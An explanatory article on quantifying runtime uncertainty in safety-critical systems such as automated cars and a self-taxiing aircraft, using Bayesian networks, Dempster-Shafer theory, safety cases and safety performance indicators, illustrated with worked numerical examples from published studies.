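# Quantifying runtime uncertainty in safety-critical systems with Bayesian networks, evidential reasoning and Dempster-Shafer theory

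## Uncertainty, evidence and safety claims

Runtime uncertainty quantification quantifies what engineers do not know about a safety-critical system while it operates. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with an automated car or an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Engineers estimate how likely the system is to cause harm in its present conditions and how far the evidence for its safety can still be trusted. They use several formalisms to do this. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables linked by tables of probabilities. Dempster-Shafer theory loosens the rules of probability so that part of the support from a source of evidence can be left uncommitted. Two other formalisms draw on Dempster-Shafer theory. Evidential reasoning combines graded assessments of several attributes, and subjective logic is a calculus of opinions that each include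 an explicit amount of uncertainty.

Regulators have begun to require the evidence that such calculations need. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). Someone then has to work out how these data affect the safety argument, which was written before deployment.

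### Chance and ignorance

Two distance sensors for a car illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. The manufacturer has sold the first for years, and its records show one failure in every 1,000 uses. Nobody can tell whether the sensor will fail on its next use, and another year of records would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and which more knowledge of the same system does not remove. The second sensor is new. Its failures also involve chance, but the engineers do not know the rate, which may be one in 100 uses or one in a million. Not knowing the rate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence can reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call aleatoric uncertainty "uncertainty in the world" and epistemic uncertainty "uncertainty about the world".

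An example shows why it matters to keep them apart. Suppose the engineers test the new sensor 1,000 times and see no failure. If they began by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, they should now put the chance of failure on the next use at 1 in 1,002, practically the same as for the old sensor. But the new sensor has a 50% chance of getting through its next 1,000 uses without a failure, compared with 37% for the old one, because its true rate may be far below 1 in 1,000. The rate may also be several times higher, which matters when a car carries two sensors of the same make, one as a backup. If the old sensors fail independently, both fail on the same use about once in a million times. For the new ones, this happens about twice in a million times, because a high failure rate would affect both.

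Reliability engineers face the same problem with structures. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person analysing it. Its example is a part whose strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The margin between strength and load averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 10.8, and the part fails if the margin drops below zero. The probability of failure is 0.0027, which accounts only for chance, assuming all four inputs are exactly right. If the engineers knew only that the average strength was between 45 and 55, the failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.010. More strength tests would narrow that range, but strength would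 still vary from one part to the next.

The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than their definitions suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, so the label depends partly on the modeller. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the related point that a richer model may reveal structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. The old sensor's one failure in 1,000 looks like pure chance until somebody logs the temperature and finds that nearly all the failures happen below freezing.

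*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty survives any amount of the kind of data a system meets in use, even though a single observation of another kind would remove it. For example, if ordinary driving never activates a backup brake circuit, ten million kilometres of it will not reveal whether the factory wired the circuit correctly, but one look inside the housing will. For safety work, I think the useful distinction is between uncertainty that data from normal use can reduce and uncertainty that only another kind of observation can reduce.

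Before collecting more data, engineers have to ask which data could resolve the uncertainty that matters to the safety claim, because a large fleet can drive many kilometres without reducing it.

Machine learning developers make a version of this split by training several neural networks on the same task and comparing their outputs. Suppose two networks each give a 50% chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. The average is 50%, and the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is one bit. If one network instead gives 90% and the other 10%, the average and the total stay the same, but about 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the networks. Developers often label the disagreement "epistemic" and the remainder "aleatoric". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) rejects those labels on the grounds that nothing in the formula refers to learning or to new data. It also adds a third term,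 which compares the averaged prediction with reality. The disagreement term is zero whenever the networks agree perfectly, even if a shared flaw in their training data makes them all wrong.

### Safety cases and why they stop being valid

A safety case is structured as a tree. The root is a claim about the whole system, such as "the car stops in time for obstacles on motorways in daylight". Subclaims support it, further subclaims support those, and the leaves are evidence, such as test reports, analyses and field records. Many engineers draw the tree in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. Rectangles contain claims, called "goals", and circles contain references to evidence, called "solutions". A parallelogram contains a "strategy", the reasoning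 that links a goal to the goals below it, for example an argument that addresses each hazard in turn. Other symbols contain the context of a claim, the justification for a step, and the assumptions.

For the car, one subclaim might be that the distance sensor fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, with a test report as its solution. An assumption attached to the strategy might be that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. If they missed one, the conclusion can be false even if every box in the diagram is accurate. According to the standard, drawing an argument in the notation does not show that it is true.

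A sound safety case can go out of date because the conditions of use, the software and the way people use the system all change. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that a car's surroundings contain situations nobody could have listed in advance, and that sensors have weaknesses, such as lens flare that distorts camera images and manhole covers that produce false radar reflections. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that every software update potentially invalidates the driving experience a company gathered before it. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax precautions to get better performance. Because no accident follows, each relaxation looks harmless while the risk climbs above the level the regulator approved. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with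 the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

Engineers therefore watch the system after approval. A runtime monitor is software that observes a system in operation and reports signs of failure or unfamiliar conditions. A safety performance indicator (SPI) connects these observations to the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), written to clarify a safety standard for autonomous products, defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A count of missed pedestrians becomes an SPI only when engineers state how many misses the safety case allows and which claim fails beyond that number. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give an example from a simulated car that detects traffic cones at roadworks. For each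 video frame, their monitor computes the share of nearby cones that the detector missed and counts a violation if the share exceeds a set limit. This is a "leading" indicator because it can give warning before anyone is harmed, unlike collision counts, which are "lagging" indicators.

Monitors and SPIs overlap, but a monitor may stop one car immediately, whereas some SPIs make sense only across a fleet. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that averages exactly this rate will still, by chance, have two or more incidents in 26% of stretches of that length, and four or more in about 2%. A single incident is therefore weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the allowed rate, but four in one stretch are hard to explain by chance.

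In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress that a claim can fail even while its safety performance indicator (SPI) stays within its threshold, although an SPI violation does count as a violation of the claim. They propose additional indicators to monitor the SPIs themselves, such as an alert whenever a loss occurs and no SPI lower in the argument gave warning.

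Herd and Heinemann observe that if the claims in a safety case are simply true or false, a safety performance indicator (SPI) can only refute a claim or leave it standing. A million uneventful kilometres then add no support to the claim until someone reviews the case. A major reason to use numerical confidence here is that it can rise gradually during uneventful operation and fall gradually with violations.

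### Risk and confidence

Those numbers can measure either risk or confidence. Risk is how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Confidence is the degree to which the evidence justifies belief in a claim. When a car drives onto ice, its risk jumps within a second, but confidence in the claim about its distance sensor does not change.

Confidence can also change as engineers gather evidence, even if the hardware stays the same. With the same starting assumption as before, 1,000 tests without a failure allow the engineers to be 63% confident that the new sensor fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident.

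Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety cases that include a probability in the claim ("the protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000") from those that make a claim without one ("the software is correct") and use probability to measure an assessor's belief in it. They suggest that an analyst might combine the approaches, with the claims expressing chance and the assessor's belief in them reflecting lack of knowledge. Denney and Pai similarly distinguish their own work, which estimates how much risk has changed, from work that estimates confidence that a system meets its target.

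It is hard to derive confidence in a whole safety argument from confidence in its parts. Suppose a top claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and each deserves 95% confidence. If the subclaims are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 60% confidence in the top claim. If nobody knows how they are related, the guaranteed minimum is 50%, because the ten 5% doubts could add up to 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations but now reserve them for special cases, because the results fall with every layer of the argument, whatever the argument is. Two subclaims may cover different hazards, or they may be independent checks on the same hazard, in which case the second should raise confidence.

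Some safety specialists distrust attempts to quantify uncertainty because a figure like 95% looks more exact than the judgement behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that relying on numbers has done damage, as when managers relied on calculated risks before the *Challenger* disaster while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. But verbal estimates can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure.

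### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), methods for assessing confidence in safety cases mostly rely on either Dempster-Shafer theory or Bayesian analysis. The Bayesian methods start from a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before observing the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of observing that evidence, whether or not H is true.

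Suppose a sensor has a fault on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor gives a warning on 99% of trips with a fault and on 2% of trips without one. The probability of a warning together with a fault is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and the probability of a warning without a fault is 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the probability of a fault when a warning appears, which is 4.7%. The warning raises the probability of a fault 47-fold, but about 95 warnings in 100 are false alarms because faults are so rare.

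Real systems have many variables, and a Bayesian network keeps track of them. It is a graph in which arrows run between variables, never in a loop, and each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. Judea Pearl developed these networks in the 1980s for computer programs that had to reason from uncertain evidence. Suppose that low sun also sets off the monitor, and that glare occurs on one trip in ten. Arrows then run from "fault" and from "glare" to "warning", and the table for "warning" might look like this:

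| Sensor fault | Glare | Probability of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.11 |
| yes | no | 0.99 |
| yes | yes | 0.99 |

With a warning and no information about the sun, the probability of a fault is still 4.7%. If the car also detects glare, the probability drops to 0.9%, because glare explains the warning well enough. If the car detects no glare, the probability rises to 9%, and neither case needs a hand-written rule.

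The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities needed. For 20 yes-or-no variables, a full list of probabilities for every combination has more than a million entries. If no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it, the tables need at most 160. Someone must still supply these numbers from data or judgement, and the tables don't show which came from ten years of records and which were guesses.

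### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory was developed to represent that difference. Arthur Dempster published the underlying mathematics of upper and lower probabilities in 1967, for problems in statistics, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

Dempster-Shafer theory begins with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function divides one unit of support, called mass, among sets of those answers, giving none to the empty set. Mass on a set of several answers represents evidence that the true answer is in the set, without favoring any answer within it.

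Suppose a car's camera views a traffic light against a low sun, and the light could be red, amber or green. The camera's software assigns a mass of 0.5 to red and 0.3 to "red or amber", because part of the evidence rules out green without distinguishing between the other two. It assigns the remaining 0.2 to "any colour", which gives no information about which colour is showing. The belief in a proposition is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with it, and so includes all the mass that does not contradict the proposition.

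| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 1 |
| amber | 0 | 0.5 |
| green | 0 | 0.2 |
| red or amber | 0.8 | 1 |

Red has a belief of 0.5, from the first mass alone, and a plausibility of 1 because no evidence contradicts it. Green has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2, from the mass on "any colour". The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the camera's evidence leaves undecided. Plausibility also equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite. The belief in "red or amber" is 0.8, so the plausibility of green is 0.2.

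A single probability for each colour cannot represent uncommitted mass. The software would have to divide that mass among the colours, and an even split would put red at about 0.72. A clear record of a junction where the light is red 72% of the time would give the same number, even though there is no doubt about how often that light shows each colour.

Bayesians can express ignorance about a probability by putting a distribution over it. The best single probability of heads is 0.5 both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for one that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. For the untossed coin, a Bayesian might spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. If the same even spread is the starting point for the other coin, 95% of the distribution lies between 0.47 and 0.53 after the 1,000 tosses. The width of the distribution represents the ignorance, and updating with Bayes' rule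 narrows it as tosses come in.

Bayesian models require someone to choose a starting distribution, and an even spread is itself a choice. Intervals avoid that choice, but Li and colleagues note that a bare interval for a failure probability doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, and that interval models, unlike Bayesian models, have no built-in way to take in new data. Dempster-Shafer theory can take in new evidence through Dempster's rule, which combines two mass functions from independent sources, discards the contradictory support and rescales the rest.

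## Bayesian networks that estimate a vehicle's risk as it drives

Suppose a car's detector misses 2% of the objects ahead in dry weather and 10% in rain, and that it rains 20% of the time. A Bayesian network for this has two variables, "rain" and "miss", with an arrow from "rain" to "miss". With no information about the weather, the probability of missing an object is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

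or 3.6%. If the car observes rain, the probability rises to 10%. The calculation also works against the direction of the arrow. Out of 1,000 objects the detector misses 36, and 20 of those misses happen in rain, so observing a miss raises the probability of rain from 20% to 56%.

Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998) call the two directions "forward" and "backward" inference in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*. They used Bayesian networks to help assessors judge safety-critical systems from mixed evidence, such as staff experience and the number of faults in the code. Those assessors had time to study the result, but a moving car needs an answer in a fraction of a second, from readings that may be wrong. If its rain sensor reports rain 90% of the time when it is raining and 5% of the time when it is dry, a report of rain makes rain 82% likely,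 and the probability of a miss is 8.5% instead of 10%.

### From a hazard analysis to a live estimate

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to automated valet parking. In its case study, the driver leaves the car at a handover area, and the car drives itself to a free space. An emergency brake engages when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance, so it does not engage if the network misses a pedestrian.

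The method starts with a hazard, in this case a collision with a pedestrian hidden by other objects. The engineers list the events that lead to it and the conditions that affect each event. Rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed all affect detection, and a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking. Each condition needs a measurable range, so fog has five grades, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres.

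Engineers can later adjust the limits of safe operation by having a program learn if-then rules from simulations. Someone has to check these rules, because two of the examples that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance print contradict each other. One places certain conditions outside the limits at any speed above 43.79 km/h. The other places the same conditions inside the limits above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy, so both rules apply to a car doing 60 km/h in light rain.

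The next step is a fault tree, which traces the hazard back to its causes through logical gates. An AND gate requires all the causes to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. Suppose that in rain the detector has a 10% chance of missing the pedestrian and the brakes have a 1% chance of failing, and that either failure prevents the car from stopping. If the two failures are independent, the probability of not stopping is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9%.

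To turn the tree into a Bayesian network, the engineers make each event a variable, each causal link an arrow and each gate a probability table. The hazard becomes the variable whose probability the network calculates. The conversion is useful because one condition can affect several events. Suppose the car had a second detector with the same miss rates as the first. Rain affects both detectors at once, so even if they fail independently in any given weather, the chance that both miss an object is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.10², or 0.23%. A network with a shared "rain" variable calculates this figure, whereas ordinary fault-tree arithmetic would multiply 3.6% by 3.6% and give 0.13%.

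Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance build three networks, each attached to a piece of evidence in the car's safety case. The first uses the share of training images that show relevant situations. The second adds the detector's own uncertainty. The software runs the detector repeatedly on the same input, with random parts of the neural network switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. The third covers testing and compares the detector's outputs with the correct answers.

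While the car drives, the software sets the environmental variables to their current readings and recalculates the rest. The paper describes two outputs, the expected performance and its variance, which measures the spread of possible values around it. The rain example shows how the two can move separately:

| Information about the weather | Expected miss rate | Standard deviation (square root of the variance) |
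|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6% | 3.2 percentage points |
| the imperfect sensor reports rain | 8.5% | 3.1 percentage points |
| certain rain | 10% | 0 |

The zero in the last row means only that the weather is no longer uncertain. The 10% may itself be a guess, and the variance doesn't include that uncertainty unless the engineers also put a probability distribution on the table entry.

In the fortiss study, domain experts supply most of the initial table values, drawing on the hazard analysis and the fault tree. One table comes from the measured share of relevant images in the data. Users can then revise the tables by hand or from simulation traces. The researchers connected the network to a car in the driving simulator CARLA and changed the weather during the drive. The network computed confidence values from the weather, road type and speed as the car drove, which shows that the calculation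 can run inside a control loop. The researchers report no comparison between these values and how often the detector missed pedestrians, so a confidence of 0.9 could mean the detector works 99% of the time or 70%.

### Threats, barriers and collisions per minute

A collision rate is easier to check than a confidence score, because researchers can count collisions. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates this rate from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers already use. The diagram puts threats on the left, a "top event" (the moment when control is lost) in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers on either side of the top event may stop the sequence.

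In the example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that steers the car and sets its speed. If it fails, the car approaches an obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The second barrier is a radar-based emergency braking system. If that fails too, the car collides.

Suppose threats arise 0.3 times a minute and the first barrier succeeds 90% of the time. Then 0.03 threats a minute get past it. If emergency braking stops 70% of those, the collision rate is

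0.3 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.009 a minute

or one collision in 111 minutes. If the success rate of emergency braking falls to 5%, the collision rate becomes 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0285 a minute, or one in 35 minutes. With several threats, the calculation adds up the rates at which they reach the top event. The probability of at least one collision in a time t is 1 − e^(−rate × t), so over ten minutes it is 8.6% at the lower rate and 25% at the higher one.

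What distinguishes ReSonAte from an ordinary bow-tie diagram is that the threat rates and the barriers' success rates depend on the current state of the car and its surroundings. The estimated success of emergency braking varies like this, with precipitation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Success of emergency braking |
|---|---|
| precipitation up to 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71% |
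| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% |
| above 0.8 | 6% |
| radar failure | 0% |

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Rain can weaken both barriers, as long as the calculation uses each barrier's failure probability in rain. The multiplication is no longer valid if the state omits a shared cause of failure. In the example with a rate of 0.009, suppose a power fault disables both barriers on 5% of occasions, and the 90% and 70% success rates already include those occasions. The true collision rate is then about 0.019 a minute, roughly twice the estimate.

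The success rates come from simulation. To measure how well the first barrier handles vehicles in the car's path, the researchers ran 300 scenes, each with one such threat and no pedestrians. If n scenes have a certain condition, such as a blurred camera, and the car loses control in k of them, the barrier's estimated success rate is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). The new distance sensor's 1 in 1,002 chance of failure came from the same rule.

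That barrier depends on six yes-or-no readings about the cameras and one continuous reading from a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. The six alone have 64 combinations, which leaves fewer than five scenes for each. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each reading separately and combine the results. For two readings, their formula amounts to multiplying the success rates for each reading and dividing by the overall success rate. If a barrier succeeds 80% of the time overall, but 60% with blur and 60% with glare, the formula gives 45% with both.

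This shortcut avoids much of the simulation, but it requires the readings to be independent of each other, both in general and among the cases where the barrier succeeds. If they aren't, the formula can give a probability above 100%. For example, if the overall success rate were 50% and each of two good conditions on its own raised it to 80%, the formula would give 128% for both together.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the risk estimates on 608 simulated drives with varied weather, blurred or partly covered cameras and changes in brightness. The car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, and collisions were more frequent when the estimated risk was higher. The researchers also compared their changing estimates with a fixed rate set to the true average, which nobody could have known beforehand. The changing estimates still fit the collisions better, with a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the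 probability that a model gives to what happened) of −709.8 against −740.7. Over 608 drives, that difference is far too large to be due to chance, although the average drive's outcome was only about 5% more probable under the changing estimates.

The estimates were too high in the worst conditions, above about one collision a minute. The paper's trend line for lower estimates suggests that those were too low. It puts the simulator's collision rate at 0.848 times the estimate plus 0.159, so an estimate of 0.3 collisions a minute corresponds to about 0.41 in the simulator. Underestimation is the more worrying error for a safety monitor because it makes fairly safe conditions look safer than they are. A production car would spend almost all its time at collision rates far below any in the test.

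The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it raised the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.7 metres in the extra time.

The same method worked on a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline and avoided obstacles. When one thruster degraded to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. The estimate moved in the right direction both times, but the researchers had not yet compared the underwater estimates with collisions over many runs.

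### When the neural network is wrong

Weather readings can help predict when a neural network is likely to do badly, but the network can also fail on a single odd image in good weather. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adds a variable for this kind of failure. Its example is a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that closely follow a lead vehicle. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a Bayesian network combines its output with the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors.

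A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each new image with those in the training images of the sign the neural network has predicted. If the difference in any of the three colour channels is too large to plausibly be due to chance, SafeML flags the reading as unreliable. The Bayesian network uses this flag to divide probability among six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the car stops relying on the sign and falls back on a simpler form of cruise control.

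In one test case, the neural network read a 30 km/h sign as 60 km/h while the car was travelling at 40 km/h, so the car appeared to be within the limit. Under these conditions and without a flag, "fully safe" is the most probable state at 42%, while "critical ML failure" has a probability of 4%. With the flag, "fully safe" drops to 2% and "critical ML failure" rises to 54%, even though the speed, distance and sensor readings all look normal.

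The monitor also flagged some signs that the neural network had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe, but a platoon that keeps falling back loses much of its purpose. The paper lists only ten cases, with fixed distances, and doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor sometimes misses a bad reading, and the car then relies on the wrong reading as it would without the monitor.

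The published probabilities also wrongly make the car look safer when it is speeding. When the monitor flags a supposed 60 km/h sign and the car is doing 40 km/h, the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 88%. At 90 km/h, that figure falls to 83%, and the probability of "fully safe" rises slightly. The likely cause is an error in the probability tables, which would be easy to miss in a demonstration that shows only the most probable state.

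### Missing causes and wrong arrows

A network that omits a cause can give misleading estimates even if its tables are accurate. Suppose the 2% miss rate in dry weather is an average. The detector misses 1% of objects with a clean lens and 21% with a dirty lens, which occurs 5% of the time. A network without a variable for dirt will estimate a 2% miss rate for a car with a dirty lens, when the correct rate is 21%.

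Differences of this size also occur with real images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. It detected 65% of the people overall, 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise rate, but enough to make 65% implausible for those conditions.

Engineers cannot add a variable for a cause that nobody has thought of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) therefore treats the experts' network as a starting point. Its first set of conditions comes from a safety standard, expert opinion and existing data, and the researchers then look for conditions that the set lacks. They had experts draw the network's arrows because learning them from data is also difficult.

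An arrow that points the wrong way can make a network mispredict the effect of a design change. In the rain example, an engineer could draw the arrow from "miss" to "rain" and fill in the tables so that every answer about observed events stayed the same. But the reversed network would wrongly predict that a better detector reduces rain.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) analyses a camera-based detector that misses 5.5% of objects overall. Its tables imply that the detector misses only 4.8% of brightly lit objects. This lower rate comes from the weather, because bright objects are common in sunshine, when detection is easy anyway, and rare in snow. If all objects were brightly lit and the weather stayed the same, the miss rate would rise to 5.9%, so an engineer who brightened every image because of the 4.8% figure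 could make detection worse.

Gansch and colleagues compare two safety measures. Based on the raw association, brightening the images appears to make the car safer, but it raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness, the measure chosen using the causal calculation, lowers the rate from 5.5% to 5.39%. The differences are small and the data are invented.

A similar effect appears in a larger example with two different sensors. Dense traffic blocks the first sensor's view and also directly impairs the second sensor. Unblocked views are associated with a 2.5-fold reduction in misses by the whole system, but preventing blocked views would achieve only a 2-fold reduction, because dense traffic would still impair the second sensor.

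Statistical associations may be enough to estimate a car's present risk, provided that conditions resemble those on which the network's probability tables were based. The network must also represent the direction of causation if engineers use it to decide how to change the car, or if the car's software uses it to choose between actions such as slowing down and switching sensors.

### Where the numbers come from

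Each additional arrow into a variable multiplies the size of its table. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no causes needs 2^n probabilities. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) argues that experts cannot supply these probabilities when there are more than three or four causes. Experts also tend to misread the questions. When asked for the probability of throat cancer in a non-smoker, many give the figure for the whole population, ignoring the fact that the person doesn't smoke.

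Each valet-parking condition has more than two values. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define grades for rain, fog, snow, speed and two kinds of lighting, which give 1,350 combinations. A variable that depended directly on all six conditions would need a probability for each combination. Engineers can keep the tables small by adding intermediate variables, such as "visibility", but they then have to assume that the weather affects detection only through visibility.

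Other shortcuts calculate a table from a few answers per cause. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* notes that existing shortcuts require the causes to act independently, which they seldom do in practice. If rain and darkness each cause 10% of objects to go undetected on their own, and they act independently, then 19% go undetected on a rainy night. Headlights reflected from a wet road might make the true figure 40%, but asking about rain and darkness separately would not reveal this.

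Simulation can fill large tables with little effort, but the results depend on the simulator. In ReSonAte, emergency braking became unreliable in heavy rain because the simulated radar became noisier as precipitation increased. The drop from about 70% to about 5% therefore reflects the simulated radar, and a real one might perform better or worse. The 608 test drives could not reveal any such difference because they used the same simulator that supplied the tables.

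*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator that is more forgiving than the real world can create false confidence by failing to expose real failures. It also reports that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Tests can instead combine real and simulated parts. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure software simulation, a real vehicle coupled to a simulation, mixed reality and full road tests. Mixed reality made what the car perceived more realistic without reducing safety or control, but some failures found in one kind of test still did not occur in another. For a Bayesian network, this suggests using the limited road tests available to check the probability table entries that change the risk estimate most.

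### Checking the network itself

A Bayesian network that can make a car slow down or stop becomes part of the safety-critical system and needs its own evidence that it is safe. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, found no published guidance on using Bayesian networks directly in safety-critical roles. Ordinary software testing is not enough, because a program can calculate correctly from a bad model. Douthwaite's example is the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, which was lost because its model of the atmosphere was oversimplified, even though its software ran as intended.

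Errors can enter through the choice of variables and arrows, the table values, the methods that learn them from data, and the approximations that make large networks fast enough to use. Dividing a continuous quantity into grades can also introduce errors. In the ReSonAte table, a change in precipitation from 0.59 to 0.61 cuts the chance that emergency braking succeeds from 71% to 4%, which more than triples the estimated collision rate. Real radar performance is unlikely to drop so sharply at 0.6. A car driving through rain near that level could switch repeatedly between "acceptable" and "stop".

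Douthwaite proposes rating each variable by how strongly it influences the network's output and how severe the consequences of an error would be, and requiring more evidence for the variables that rate highest. In the ReSonAte example, the radar's performance in heavy rain would deserve more attention than a slight blur in one camera. The effort still grows with the size of the network. Herd and colleagues argue that a single network covering all the relevant dependencies in a vehicle is particularly difficult to build and maintain, so they prefer separate models for individual components.

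Fenton and colleagues see the main benefit of Bayesian networks as making an assessor's assumptions visible so that other people can check them. For example, an illustrative table in their paper gives the probability that a software product has low reliability. Under heavy use, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the number of faults goes from low to medium, although more faults should make low reliability more likely. Readers can find this mistake quickly because the table is printed in full. Mistakes about the world are harder to find by reading, and Fenton and colleagues accept that only operational testing can validate the predictions.

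## A self-steering aircraft and a safety case updated in operation

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) study an uncrewed aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer. The safety claim is simple to calculate with because it concerns distance, namely that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. Professional pilots provided this performance objective. An aircraft 3 metres off the centreline is still on the pavement, but it is more likely to run off the side.

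The aircraft cannot check this claim directly, because its true position is unknown. If the network estimates an offset of 1 metre when the real one is 3 metres, the claim is false even though the reading looks normal. Asaadi and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the true offset is below 2 metres, given everything the aircraft can observe.

### From the claim to a number

The calculation needs an estimate of the network's error. An earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019), uses a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that starts with a prior over whole functions. Here the function maps each image to the network's error on it. Images with known errors narrow the range of plausible functions, but the error stays uncertain for images unlike any of these. Adding the error distribution to the network's estimate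 gives a distribution for the true position.

Suppose the network's estimate is 1.5 metres to the right. If its errors on similar images average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the aircraft has an 84% probability of being within the limits. If the image is unfamiliar and the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, the probability drops to 62%, even though the estimate is the same.

Gaussian processes are slow with inputs as large as images, so the 2020 study uses 280 decision trees instead. The trees take an image and give the probability that the true position falls in each of nine intervals. Seven intervals are within the 2-metre limits, and one is beyond them on each side.

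The claim can fail even when the network is accurate, because the aircraft has inertia and the controller takes time to correct its course. Asaadi and colleagues represent these effects with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same variables for successive moments. In it, the true position depends on the previous true position and on the previous estimates of offset and heading, which determined the steering. The current image also affects the estimate of position. A runtime monitor reports whether that image is unlike the training data, in which case it is weaker evidence of where the aircraft is. The claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals, which was about 95% in one test scenario.

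The software forecasts two seconds ahead by running the network forward in six steps of 0.33 seconds, without new observations. The researchers chose two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The forecast becomes less certain with each step.

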